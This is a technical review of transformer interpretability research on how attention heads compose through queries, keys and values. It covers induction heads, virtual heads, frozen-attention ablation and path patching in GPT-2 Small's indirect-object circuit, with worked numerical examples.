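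Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Token Before the Value Is the Key*, tested induction through keys in a small model trained for the purpose. Two records in a prompt had the same cue word, and only an earlier name distinguished them. Cutting the connection that carried the name to the answer positions often made the model pick the wrong record. Restoring the original keys at those positions corrected the errors, but restoring the values didn't.

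### When induction heads appear in training

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers at many points during training. The smallest had one layer and the largest had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. Because weights are hard to interpret in models with MLP layers, the paper defines an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and it raises the logit of the token it attends to.

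"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) compared the formation of induction heads with in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it sees more text. It measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this difference rose from less than 0.15 nats (units of loss) to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models had no bump and never developed induction heads.

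That is a correlation, and other things may have changed in the same window. Olsson and colleagues therefore altered the architecture so that each head could mix the previous position's key into the current one:

new k_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}

Here α is a number that each head learns, and σ turns it into a fraction between 0 and 1. This change puts information about the previous token directly into the keys, which otherwise requires a previous-token head. One-layer models with the change developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. This is good evidence that small models had lacked keys with information about the previous token, but weaker evidence about large models, where other mechanisms may also matter.

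The researchers also removed heads one at a time from the small models. In those without MLP layers, nearly all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. They didn't run this test on the full-scale models.

### Fixing parts of the circuit during training

Induction heads may appear suddenly because several parts have to be in place before any of them is useful. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* They used a method they call clamping, which fixes some of a model's activations at their ideal values from the start of training while the rest of the model learns.

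The models were two-layer attention-only transformers. Each training sequence had two images of handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then one of the two images again, whose label the model had to give. There were 50 characters and five labels, and the pairings changed at random between sequences, so the model couldn't memorize them. Its accuracy first plateaued at about 50%, when it was choosing between the two labels in the sequence, and later rose abruptly to 99.99%.

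The clamping experiments used a single head in the second layer:

| What the researchers fixed | How the rest was learned |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a change lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| The writer's attention to the previous token | Plateau and a change of similar shape |
| Everything the first layer does | A sharper change, about 75,000 iterations |
| The copying of the label to the output | A short plateau, then a change of about 50,000 iterations |
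| The whole matching operation | A smooth improvement with no plateau |
| The first layer and the copying | A nearly smooth improvement |

Providing the attention pattern of the previous-token head barely helped, so learning to attend one token back wasn't the main obstacle. Singh and colleagues concluded that three parts interact: the first layer's writing of the previous token, the reader's matching of queries to keys, and the reader's copying of the label. They illustrated this with a simple model that learns three vectors, a, b and c, and has a loss that depends only on the products a_i b_j c_k. The gradient for each vector is multiplied by the other two, so all three learn slowly while they are small.

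The division into parts also predicted how changing the data would affect learning. Of the two parts, more characters slowed only the matching and more labels slowed only the copying, but either change to the data delayed the change in the full model.

In the finished model with all eight second-layer heads, removing the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by only about 1%, and removing any other single head made almost no difference. Three previous-token heads fed the induction heads, and any one of the three was enough to bring at least one strong induction head above chance. Removing one previous-token head at a time would therefore have understated how much the induction heads depend on them.

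### Which route trained models use

Neither study compared the two routes. Olsson and colleagues kept position out of the residual stream in their own models, so those models couldn't use pointer arithmetic. Singh and colleagues clamped the steps of the key route. Olsson and colleagues reported evidence of pointer arithmetic in GPT-2, where an earlier head copies the position of the current token's previous occurrence, but they didn't say how many of GPT-2's induction heads depend on it.

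*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) compares the two routes more directly. It trained a transformer with two attention layers, one head in each, to recall the label that had followed an item. Position embeddings were added to the residual stream, so the model could have used either route. It learned the key route, in which the first head attended to the previous token and copied the item to its label's position. This fits the expectation that the key route is easier to learn, though the evidence comes from a single synthetic task in a very small model.

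Recent evidence also suggests that language models with rotary encoding build induction through keys. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) examined four induction heads in a 127-million-parameter model trained on English. Between 84% and 88% of their queries and keys lay in the pairs of entries that rotary encoding turns slowly, which change little with distance and so suit matching by content. The keys depended on two previous-token heads, and removing both lowered one induction head's score from 0.70 to 0.01. The queries came through the first MLP layer and a first-layer head that passes on the current token. That head composes with the induction heads through their queries, but it doesn't point to an earlier position.

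The evidence from two larger models is weaker. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed eight previous-token heads from Pythia 1B, and the model's accuracy at continuing repeated random tokens fell from 4.05% to zero. Removing randomly chosen heads instead left accuracy at 4.40%. In OLMo 1B, removing nine previous-token heads lowered accuracy from 1.00% to zero, but removing random heads raised it to 2.20%, which is a larger change. Both models had low accuracy before any heads were removed, so it could not fall far.

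Cheng and colleagues studied hybrid models, which alternate attention with cheaper layers that process text recurrently or look at only a short window. In Qwen3.5-4B, they disrupted the information about the previous token at the answer's position. This reduced the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one by an average of 1.44 logits across 200 pairs of prompts. Restoring only the key at that position in the next attention layer recovered 1.42 logits, or 98.3%, while restoring the value or the query recovered much less. The information was written by a recurrent layer rather than a head, but it still reached the attention layer through the key. The experiment can't rule out a pointer written at the current token, because the disruption would have left it intact.

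On a related task, models do seem to use something like a pointer. Earlier studies found that when a prompt lists several groups of associated things and then asks about one of them, language models retrieve the answer by the group's place in the list. This index counts groups rather than tokens, so a model has to compute it and can't simply copy it from a position embedding. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) proposes two further mechanisms, one that uses the content of the queried item and another that uses a direct pointer to the answer.

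Some models need both key and query composition for induction. Masked diffusion language models generate text by filling in masked tokens, with access to the text on both sides. Every masked position has the same embedding, so a head there, unlike an ordinary induction head, can't build a useful query from the current token. Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, trained such models with two and three attention layers and no MLP layers. They found first-layer heads that copy the previous token and others that copy the next one. Induction heads in the second layer compare what one of these heads wrote at the mask with what the same head wrote at the source position.

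Catruna and Radoi then split the induction heads' attention scores by which component supplied the query and which supplied the key. In all six models they analysed, the largest term was the one in which the same first-layer head supplied both. This is the interaction term of the expansion, and it contributed between 2.7 and 8.3 to the score. No other term reached 2.4.

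## 2021: Value composition and why it must be read from the output

Value composition does not affect the later head's attention pattern, unlike the composition that builds induction heads. When Elhage and colleagues described value composition in 2021, researchers had already debated for several years how much one can learn from attention weights.

### Earlier attempts to read influence from attention

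Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether the words with the largest attention weights are responsible for a prediction. Their main models used recurrent networks rather than transformers. The network read a text word by word in both directions, and a single attention layer averaged its states into one vector for a classifier. On film reviews, the rank correlation between the attention weights and a gradient-based measure of each word's importance was about 0.37. For each text, they also kept the states fixed and used optimization to search for very different weights that gave nearly the same prediction. For one negative review, the trained model attended mostly to "waste", but weights concentrated on "was" gave the same prediction.

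This can happen because the classifier receives only the weighted average. If two states have the same component along the direction the classifier uses, moving weight from one to the other doesn't change its output. Each state in a recurrent network can also hold information from the whole text, which Jain and Wallace suspected was the main problem. When they used a simpler encoder that processed each word separately, the correlation rose to about 0.65.

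Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so finding new weights separately for each text doesn't show that a trained model could produce them. They also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. They succeeded in training complete models to imitate the original predictions with different attention weights, but these weights differed less from the original than Jain and Wallace's alternatives did. They then gave several sets of weights to a classifier that saw each word in isolation. On detecting diabetes from hospital records, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) was 0.753 with the original model's weights, 0.503 with the imitating model's and 0.404 with uniform weights.

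Both papers studied a single attention layer, so neither addressed heads that feed other heads. They also compared sets of weights without measuring the vectors that the weights multiply.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured those vectors in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. For each pair of positions, they computed the length of A_ij W_OV x_j, the vector that the head moves between them. They studied BERT, a transformer whose heads put large weights on the token that separates two passages. The vectors at that token were short, so the heads moved little from it. Across the model, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 at separator tokens and −0.06 at ordinary ones. The value-weighted attention patterns of Elhage and colleagues are similar, but they use the length of the value vector before W_O is applied. Neither measure includes the vector's direction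 or identifies which earlier component wrote it.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to follow influence through several layers. Their method, attention rollout, averages the heads in each layer and mixes the result equally with the identity matrix, which represents the residual stream. It then multiplies the matrices of successive layers. With two layers, this gives

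(½I + ½A₂)(½I + ½A₁) = ¼(I + A₁ + A₂ + A₂A₁)

*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains that each entry of the product is the sum of the strengths of all paths between two positions, where a path's strength is found by multiplying the weights along it.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model that predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input word in turn with an unknown-word token and recorded how much the prediction changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the final layer's raw attention and 0.71 with rollout. On a sentiment model based on BERT, they used gradients instead of word replacement, and the correlations were only 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. They warned that rollout is biased toward the first tokens in models with a causal mask, such as GPT-2.

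Rollout leaves out the OV matrices, so a head that copies nothing counts as much as one that copies everything. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, therefore use it to describe how attention spreads, not as a causal explanation of predictions. They also note a mathematical limitation, which is that multiplying the matrices of successive layers can make the rows of the rollout matrix similar, giving every reading position nearly the same profile of sources. The rows became more similar with depth in their trained models, and they caution that this isn't in itself evidence of learning.

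### Why the reader's pattern stays the same

To isolate the values, imagine giving the reader three copies of the residual stream, one for each input: x^Q for queries, x^K for keys and x^V for values. In an ordinary run the copies are identical. The formulas for a head become

s_ij = (x_i^Q)ᵀ W_QK x_j^K / √d_head

output at i = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j^V

The score contains neither W_V nor x^V. Softmax computes the attention weights from the scores alone, so the pattern A depends only on x^Q and x^K. If x_j^V changes by Δx_j and the other two copies stay as they were, every attention weight is exactly the same as before, and

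change in output at i = Σ_j A_ij W_OV Δx_j

This holds for changes of any size. To remove a writer from the values, set Δx_j to the negative of its output at each position. If the writer's output doubles, its effect through the values doubles, and the effects of two writers add up. Effects through queries or keys generally have neither property, because they pass through softmax.

If an earlier head adds the same vector c at every source position, its effect through the keys shifts all of a query's scores equally, so softmax cancels it. Its effect through the values adds W_OV c to the later head's output at every query position, because each query's attention weights sum to one.

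A change to the value at position j can affect the output at j and at every later position, in proportion to the weights in column j of the attention pattern. A researcher who checks only the last position of a prompt may therefore miss the effect.

The proof that the pattern is unchanged still holds with layer normalization, provided that each copy is normalized separately. The formula for the output is no longer exact, because changing x_j^V also changes the factor by which the model rescales it. Holding that factor fixed makes the formula exact again.

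In an ordinary run, removing an earlier head's output changes the later head's query, key and value inputs, and may change its attention pattern. Any change in the pattern comes entirely from the queries and keys. Whether or not the pattern changes, the removal may also have an effect through the values.

### An example with a fixed pattern

Suppose a reader at position 3 has attention weights (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), and its values have two entries. To keep the numbers simple, let W_O be the identity matrix, so the head's output is just the weighted average of the values. A writer then adds (−1, 1) to one of the values:

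| Change | Values at positions 1, 2 and 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 0) | (0.9, 0) |
| Add (−1, 1) at position 2 | (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0) | (0.2, 0.7) |
| Add (−1, 1) at position 3 | (1, 0), (1, 0), (−1, 1) | (0.8, 0.1) |

The attention weights are (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) in all three cases, so adding the same vector has seven times as large an effect at position 2 as at position 3. The effect is also proportional to the size of the added vector, so adding a seventh of it at position 2 would have the same effect as adding all of it at position 3. Adding the full vector at both positions gives (0.1, 0.8), which is the original output plus the two separate effects.

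Value-weighted attention, which multiplies each weight by the length of its value, would be misleading here. Before any change, it is (0.2, 0.7, 0). The change at position 2 has a large effect on the output but does not alter this, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same length. Value-weighted attention does change, to (0.2, 0.7, 0.14), after the change at position 3, even though the effect on the output is small.

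### What to measure in the output

The most direct way to measure value composition is by the change in the head's output vector. For the write at position 2, this change is (−0.7, 0.7), which has length 0.99. The measure includes changes in every direction, even those that no later component reads, so a large change need not affect the model's predictions.

The output vector can also stay the same when the values change. If the writer adds (−1, 1) at position 2 and (7, −7) at position 3, the two contributions cancel and the output stays at (0.9, 0). Splitting the output by source position would show both contributions. They would not cancel at another reading position with different weights.

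A researcher can also project the change onto a chosen direction, such as one that represents plurality. This shows whether the head has changed something the researcher cares about, but it misses any change at right angles to that direction. In the example, the projection onto (1, 0) is −0.7, while the projection onto (1, 1) is zero.

A token's row in the unembedding matrix is the natural direction for measuring a head's effect on predictions. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) uses it to find heads that retrieve an answer in a different form from the one in the text, such as attending to "Paris" to produce "France". The method scores a head by how much its output from the relevant passage contributes to the answer's logit, compared with its output from elsewhere. A head that attends strongly to the passage scores near zero if its output is at right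 angles to the answer's direction. This is reasonable for a study of answers, but the same head could be passing information to a later head.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, first subtract the average unembedding row over the vocabulary. Raising every logit equally leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the subtraction is meant to credit a component only for raising a token's logit relative to the others. They also found that a component's contribution can differ from its causal effect. Their method assigned large contributions to first-layer components whether or not the prompt contained the task under study.

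Sometimes a single head is too small a unit to analyze alone. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* studies models in which several heads together update one subspace of the residual stream. Its measure, effective subspace attention, combines the heads' attention patterns with what their OV matrices pass into that subspace. This can clearly show the heads' combined contribution even when their individual patterns are unreadable.

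The change in the model's final logits takes later processing into account, and the change in loss summarizes it in one number. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, with unembedding rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and that the final residual stream contains only this head's output. The write at position 2 then has these effects:

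| Token | Logit before | Logit after | Change in loss if this token is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | +0.66 |
| B | 0 | 0.7 | −0.74 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.04 |

A researcher who looked only at C's logit would see no effect. Averaging the loss over many texts can hide the effect too. If A and B are each correct half the time, the average loss falls by only 0.04, although the write changes every prediction substantially.

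An effect may also not show up in the final logits because a later component compensates for it, or because the information is used at another position. If the reading head writes at position 3 and a later head copies the result to position 8, the logits at position 3 may not change.

### Virtual attention heads

The value-side formula also shows what two composed heads do together. Let the writer have pattern A₁ and matrix W_OV1, and the reader A₂ and W_OV2. At position j the writer adds

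o_j = Σ_k A₁,jk W_OV1 x_k

where x_k is the residual vector the writer read at position k. The part of the reader's output that comes from this is

Σ_j A₂,ij W_OV2 o_j = Σ_k (A₂A₁)_ik W_OV2 W_OV1 x_k

This has the same form as the output of a single head, and Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is A₂A₁ and its OV matrix is W_OV2 W_OV1. A₂A₁ is a valid attention pattern because its weights are never negative, each row sums to one, and no position attends to a later one.

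For example, suppose both heads give a weight of 0.8 to the previous token and 0.2 to the current one. Away from the start of the text, the virtual head gives 0.64 to the token two places back, 0.32 to the previous token and 0.04 to the current one, although neither real head attends two places back. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend to the previous token but not heads that attend two tokens back, and suggested that virtual heads may do this instead. A virtual head could also do something more abstract, such as attend to the subject of the previous clause.

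Virtual heads greatly outnumber real ones. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, but 9,504 possible virtual heads made from two heads and 380,160 made from three. Elhage and colleagues thought virtual heads might suit tasks that need little information, such as tracking whether a text is in the past or present tense. A real head has dozens of dimensions for moving information, which is more than such a task needs.

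Query and key composition don't produce a virtual head. If the writer changes only the reader's queries or keys, the pattern changes from A to A′, and the reader's output at position i changes by

Σ_j (A′_ij − A_ij) W_OV2 x_j

The writer's vector affects how much the reader copies from each source, but it does not appear in this sum, so the reader copies other content. The new weights also depend on all the scores in the row, so the effect can't be written as a fixed matrix applied to what the writer read.

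The text "red fox saw red" from the induction example shows the difference. The previous-token head copies the first "red" to the position of "fox", and the induction head at the second "red" attends to "fox" with a weight of 0.97. But the induction head's W_V doesn't read the part of the stream that holds the copied "red", so W_OV2 W_OV1 is zero and no content moves along the path from the first "red" to the second. The first "red" matters only because it makes the induction head attend to "fox". Rollout would still record a strong flow of content between the two positions, because multiplying the two attention patterns gives 0.97 for that path.

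### Removing virtual heads by freezing attention

Elhage and colleagues wanted to know how much virtual heads contribute to a model's predictions. Weight-based measurements of individual pairs of heads had suggested that value composition was insignificant in their two-layer model, but many small contributions could still add up. Ordinary ablation couldn't test this because the model never computes a virtual head's output separately, so there is no output to set to zero.

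Their solution was to run the model several times on the same text with its attention patterns fixed:

1. Run the model normally and save every head's attention pattern.
2. Run it again with the saved patterns. Compute and save each head's output, but add zero to the residual stream in its place. Record the loss.
3. Run it again with the saved patterns. Compute and save each head's new output, but add the output saved in run 2. Record the loss.
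4. Repeat, each time adding the outputs from the previous run.

In run 2, every head and the unembedding read only the embeddings, so the loss reflects the direct path from each token to the prediction. In run 3, the stream also contains each head's output when it reads the embeddings alone, so the loss also reflects the effects of individual heads. Run 4 adds the effects of virtual heads made from two heads. Each further run allows paths through one more head.

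Suppose a two-layer model has one head per layer and a residual stream that is a single number. Its input is one token with an embedding of 1, so both heads attend only to that token. The first head's OV matrix multiplies by 2, and the second's multiplies by 3.

| Run | Added by heads 1 and 2 | Final value | Saved for the next run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 2 and 3 |
| 3 | 2 and 3 | 6 | 2 and 9 |
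| 4 | 2 and 9 | 12 | 2 and 9 |

In run 3, the second head reads 1 + 2 = 3 and computes 9, but the model adds the 3 from run 2 instead. Run 4 gives 12, the model's normal output. The last increase, from 6 to 12, is the virtual head's contribution of 3 × 2 × 1.

In the real experiment, Elhage and colleagues compared losses instead of final values. Adding the virtual heads reduced the loss only slightly. Most of the model's performance came from the direct path and from individual heads, especially those in the second layer. They later found a bug that had distorted their diagram of composition between heads, and the corrected diagram showed more composition. The bug affected only that diagram, not the loss results.

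Composition could still be important in the model despite this result, because the saved patterns already include every effect of query and key composition. An induction head, for example, attends to the right token even in run 2, when the stream no longer contains the previous-token head's output, and its contribution in run 3 counts as that of an individual head. Elhage and colleagues mention that variants of the algorithm could isolate query or key composition instead.

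"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" also gave theoretical reasons to expect virtual heads to matter more in other models, particularly larger ones. These reasons included the number of virtual heads available, but the paper didn't test the expectation.

*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* found strong value composition in an even smaller model, with two layers of one head each, so size isn't the only thing that matters. The model was given two names, then one of them again, and had to output the name that was not repeated. Subtracting the first head's output from one of the second head's inputs lowered accuracy by about 93% for the value input, 100% for the query input and 27% for the key input. The first head gathers information about the names at the position of the repeated name, and the second head attends there.

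Because the model has no layer normalization, subtracting from the value input must have left the second head's attention pattern unchanged, yet accuracy fell by 93%. This shows that value composition can be essential in a small model, but not that it usually is, since the model learned only this one task.

The researcher must also choose which attention pattern to freeze. In the numerical example, suppose the writer supplies (−1, 1) at position 2 and also affects the reader's keys, so that without the writer the weights would be one third each. Removing both effects changes the second entry of the output from 0.7 to 0. If the researcher freezes the pattern recorded with the writer present, the value route accounts for all 0.7. Freezing the pattern recorded without the writer attributes only 0.33 to the value route and the rest to the change in attention. Both calculations are exact. The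 2021 algorithm uses the pattern from the normal run, in which the writer is present.

When the attention patterns are frozen, the logits of an attention-only model are a linear function of its input tokens, apart from layer normalization. Several later methods, including attribution graphs, build on this.

### When changed content redirects a later head

The proof applies only to the reader's own attention pattern. The reader adds its output to the residual stream, where later heads can use it in their queries and keys. Value composition between two heads can therefore change a third head's attention pattern, as happens in a GPT-2 Small circuit that Chen and colleagues retraced.

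Suppose a later head at position 3 computes its query by multiplying the second entry of the reader's output by 4. One of its three sources has a key of 1 and the other two have keys of 0. Before the write at position 2, the query is 0 and each source gets a weight of 0.33. After the write, the reader's output is (0.2, 0.7), the query is 2.8, and the first source gets a weight of 0.89. The reader's own weights are (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) both before and after the write.

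If the researcher freezes every attention pattern in the model, the later head's weight stays at 0.33 and this effect disappears from the logits. To measure the effect, the researcher must change only the reader's values and let all later heads recompute their attention.

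## 2022 to 2026: Testing each input of a head by intervention

The frozen-attention algorithm of 2021 measured all the virtual heads in a model together. To find out how one head affects another, a researcher has to change the later head's query, key or value input and leave the other two unchanged. Researchers have done this since 2022, first in GPT-2 Small and later in models with tens of billions of parameters.

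### Why removing the whole writer is not enough

Suppose the reader can attend to two sources, and each source's value is a single number. Without the writer, the sources have equal scores, and their values are 0 and 2. The writer adds 1.1 to the second source's score through its key, and adds 2 to its value.

| Writer removed from | Attention weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25, 0.75 | 3 |
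| Key only | 0.5, 0.5 | 2 |
| Value only | 0.25, 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Both | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |

Ablating the whole writer changes the attention pattern and lowers the output from 3 to 1, but this doesn't show how much of the drop comes from the change in attention. Removing the writer from the value alone lowers the output by 1.5, and removing it from the key alone lowers it by 1, so the value route matters more. The separate drops add up to 2.5 rather than 2 because the head multiplies attention weights by values.

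In a full model, ablation also changes every route that passes through other heads.

### Path patching

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching, which changes what one head sends to one chosen input of another. It needs two prompts, an original and a replacement, and four runs of the model:

1. Run the model on each prompt and save every head's output.
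2. Run the original prompt again, holding every head's output at its original value except the writer's, which comes from the replacement prompt. Save the query, key or value that the reader would compute from this residual stream.
3. Run the original prompt a last time. Give the reader the saved query, key or value, and let everything after it recompute normally.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks routes that pass through a third head. The MLP layers still recompute, so the measured effect can include the effect of the writer's output through those layers.

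The first thing to inspect depends on which input the researcher changed:

- **Query:** the reader's attention weights at the position of the changed query, which form one row of its pattern.
- **Key:** the weights in every row that can attend to the changed position.
- **Value:** the reader's output. Its attention weights can't change, so a difference there would point to a mistake in the experiment.

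The final logits are a useful second measurement in all three cases, but they also depend on how later components respond. Researchers still combine head interventions with logit measurements. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) replaces a head's activation with one from a prompt whose last rotation goes the other way, freezes the other heads, and measures the difference between the two answers' logits.

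### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues developed the method to explain how GPT-2 Small finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56. The replacement prompts used the same sentence templates with three unrelated names, so they kept the grammar but had no repeated name.

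The researchers worked backward from the logits and found a circuit of 26 heads. Its main steps, in the order the model computes them, use all three kinds of composition:

| Where | Heads | What they write | What it feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "went" | Previous-token heads L2H2 and L4H11 | The previous token is "John" | Keys of the induction heads |
| Second "John" | Induction heads L5H5 and L6H9, duplicate-token heads L0H1 and L3H0 | Where the first "John" is | Values of the S-Inhibition heads |
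| Final "to" | S-Inhibition heads L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10 | Which name and position to avoid | Queries of the Name Mover heads |
| Final "to" | Name Mover heads L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 | "Mary" | Logits |

**Keys.** At the second "John", the induction heads attend to "went", the token after the first "John". Wang and colleagues patched the route from each earlier head to the induction heads' keys at "went". L2H2 and L4H11, which both attend mainly to the previous token, had the largest effects in favour of the right answer. They also patched routes into the induction heads' queries at the second "John" and found no significant effect. Olsson and colleagues had reported that GPT-2 contains induction built through queries, but these induction heads seem to use the key route.

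This test measured the effect on the final logits, not on the induction heads' attention, so the effect first had to pass through the S-Inhibition and Name Mover heads. Evidence about attention came from a separate test on repeated random tokens, where L5H5 and L6H9 were among the five heads with the strongest induction patterns.

From the final "to", the S-Inhibition heads attend to the second "John" with an average weight of 0.51. Their output contains information about the position of the first "John", although they don't attend to it directly. Their values must therefore carry this information from the second "John", where the duplicate-token and induction heads write it.

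Wang and colleagues patched all three inputs of the S-Inhibition heads. The values had the largest effect, the keys had a smaller one, and the queries had no significant effect. Patching the values does not change the S-Inhibition heads' own attention pattern, but it changes what they write at the final "to", and the Name Movers' attention depends on that output.

To find out what the S-Inhibition heads write, the researchers replaced their outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Some of these had different names in the same places. In others, "Mary" and the first "John" traded places, which inverts the information about position. The logit difference between the right and wrong names changed as follows:

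| Name information | Original position information | Inverted position information |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Names exchanged | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Position information matters more than name information. Reversing position information alone made the model prefer "John". When both were reversed, the Name Movers attended to the first "John" and copied it instead of "Mary".

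The position information comes mostly from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Changing it in those heads' outputs lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as changing it in the S-Inhibition heads' outputs. Changing the name but not its position had less than 8% of the effect. These experiments replaced whole outputs, so they show what information those outputs carry, while the path patching shows that this information passes mainly through the S-Inhibition heads' values.

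**Queries.** The S-Inhibition heads also had the largest effects when Wang and colleagues patched paths into the Name Movers' queries. Patching all four at once lowered the logit difference and this time also moved some of the Name Movers' attention from "Mary" to the first "John".

Even when a changed query or key alters a head's attention pattern, the head's output may stay the same. For example, a Name Mover that shifted its attention from one "John" to the other would still copy "John". The researchers therefore added the weights on the two mentions when they compared attention with output. The total attention to a name had a correlation of more than 0.81 with how far the head's output pointed toward that name's logit.

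Wang and colleagues reported testing all three inputs for only one group of readers in the circuit, the S-Inhibition heads. They didn't patch the Name Movers' keys or values. They argued that the keys at "Mary" probably contain little about the task, because "Mary" comes so early in the sentence, and that the value matrices appear to just copy names.

### When other heads compensate

Wang and colleagues also ablated heads by replacing their outputs with averages over sentences containing three unrelated names. Zeroing the outputs had given noisy results. When they ablated all three Name Movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

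Other heads in the last three layers, which had previously contributed little, took over copying "Mary". One head that normally lowers the logit of "Mary" lowered it less, and another, L10H7, began to raise it. L10H7 takes much of its query from L9H6 and L9H9, so ablating them probably weakened its attention to "Mary" through Q-composition. Wang and colleagues suspected that the takeover arises from dropout, which randomly disables parts of the model during training, but they did not test this.

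Later heads may compensate for an intervention, so a small change in the logits doesn't show that a head was unimportant, or that the head receiving its output didn't use it. This also applies to path patching, which recomputes later heads in its last run. Measuring the receiving head's attention weights and output first is safer, because both are computed before any later head can compensate.

Ablating whole groups of heads reduces the problem. Wang and colleagues kept only the circuit's 26 heads active, which preserved 87% of the model's logit difference, and then removed one group at a time. The logit difference was 1.31 without the previous-token heads, 0.97 without the induction heads, 0.60 without the duplicate-token heads and 0.24 without the S-Inhibition heads. The last two induction heads and the third duplicate-token head in these groups have less distinct attention patterns than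 the heads in the table. Each group therefore matters, but these results don't show which input it acts through.

### Testing a complete account of induction heads

In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) tested whether any routes matter beyond those included in a hypothesis. They fed an unrelated text into every other route and measured how much the model's loss changed. To do this, they treated the model as if each route had its own copy of the input.

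They applied this to two induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. According to the usual account of induction, the value should depend only on the token the head attends to, the query only on the current token, and the key only on the previous-token head's output.

Causal scrubbing is a more general method, in which a hypothesis can also state which different activations are interchangeable. Researchers had used it in 2022 to test the same account in a model of the same design, on tokens where induction is especially useful. In both experiments, 0% means that the hypothesis did no better than feeding the induction heads an unrelated text, and 100% means that it fully preserved the loss:

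| Claim tested | Path patching, all tokens | Causal scrubbing, selected tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Value depends only on the source token | 64.1% | 90% |
| Query depends only on the current token | 48.7% | 51% |
| Key depends only on the previous-token head | 53.3% | 79% |
| All three together | 28.2% | 35% |

The two columns aren't directly comparable, partly because the experiments used different tokens. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also counted every change in loss as an error, whether the loss rose or fell, while the causal scrubbing experiment compared average losses, so a rise on one token could cancel a fall on another. That experiment also tested a stricter claim about the key, in which the previous-token head could pass on only the previous token.

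In both experiments, the simple account left most of the induction heads' behavior unexplained. The shortfall for values shows that V-composition, which the simple account omits, contributes to induction. Most of this contribution comes from first-layer heads that attend to their own position and re-encode the token there, so it moves no information between positions. Including the paths through these heads raised the value score to 86.2% with path patching and 97% with causal scrubbing.

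Queries and keys also used more context than in the simple account. Letting both draw on the last few tokens raised the combined score to 55.2% with path patching and 76% with causal scrubbing. This is consistent with induction heads matching more than one previous token.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then looked at individual words to see where their hypothesis failed. One of the two heads also raised the probability of names that had appeared earlier, whether or not the preceding token matched. Adding routes for this behaviour brought the score to 73.5%. With causal scrubbing, the best hypothesis reached 91%, but it left four first-layer heads almost unrestricted. A more specific version, which treated three of them as if they attended only to copies of the current token, recovered 86%.

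A high score shows that the listed routes are sufficient, but the model may also use others. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of several identical components that decide by majority vote. A hypothesis that includes just over half of them would score 100%, even though the rest also vote.

### Unnatural inputs and normalization

The choice of replacement activations can affect the result as much as the choice of route. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compared two replacements in GPT-2 Small, using prompts that ended with a number and a hyphen, as at the start of a range. Without any replacement, the model continued with another number 88.1% of the time. Replacing head L5H6's activations with its activations from a prompt with random noise added lowered this to 82.5%, while using those from a prompt with a different number left it at 88.0%. When they replaced the activations of all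 the heads, noise lowered the rate to 26.9% and a different number left it at 88.1%.

The noise removed the information that the prompt contained a number. Swapping one number for another kept that information and changed only which number it was. It also kept the activations closer to those the model normally produces, so later heads were less likely to be responding to inputs unlike those in training.

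Subtracting a writer's output carries the same risk. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* subtracted the first-layer head's output from each input of the second-layer head in a two-layer model with one head per layer. Accuracy fell by 100% for the query input, 93% for the value input and 27% for the key input. The paper's abstract emphasizes query-key interactions, but its main text concludes that the model relies heavily on Q- and V-composition.

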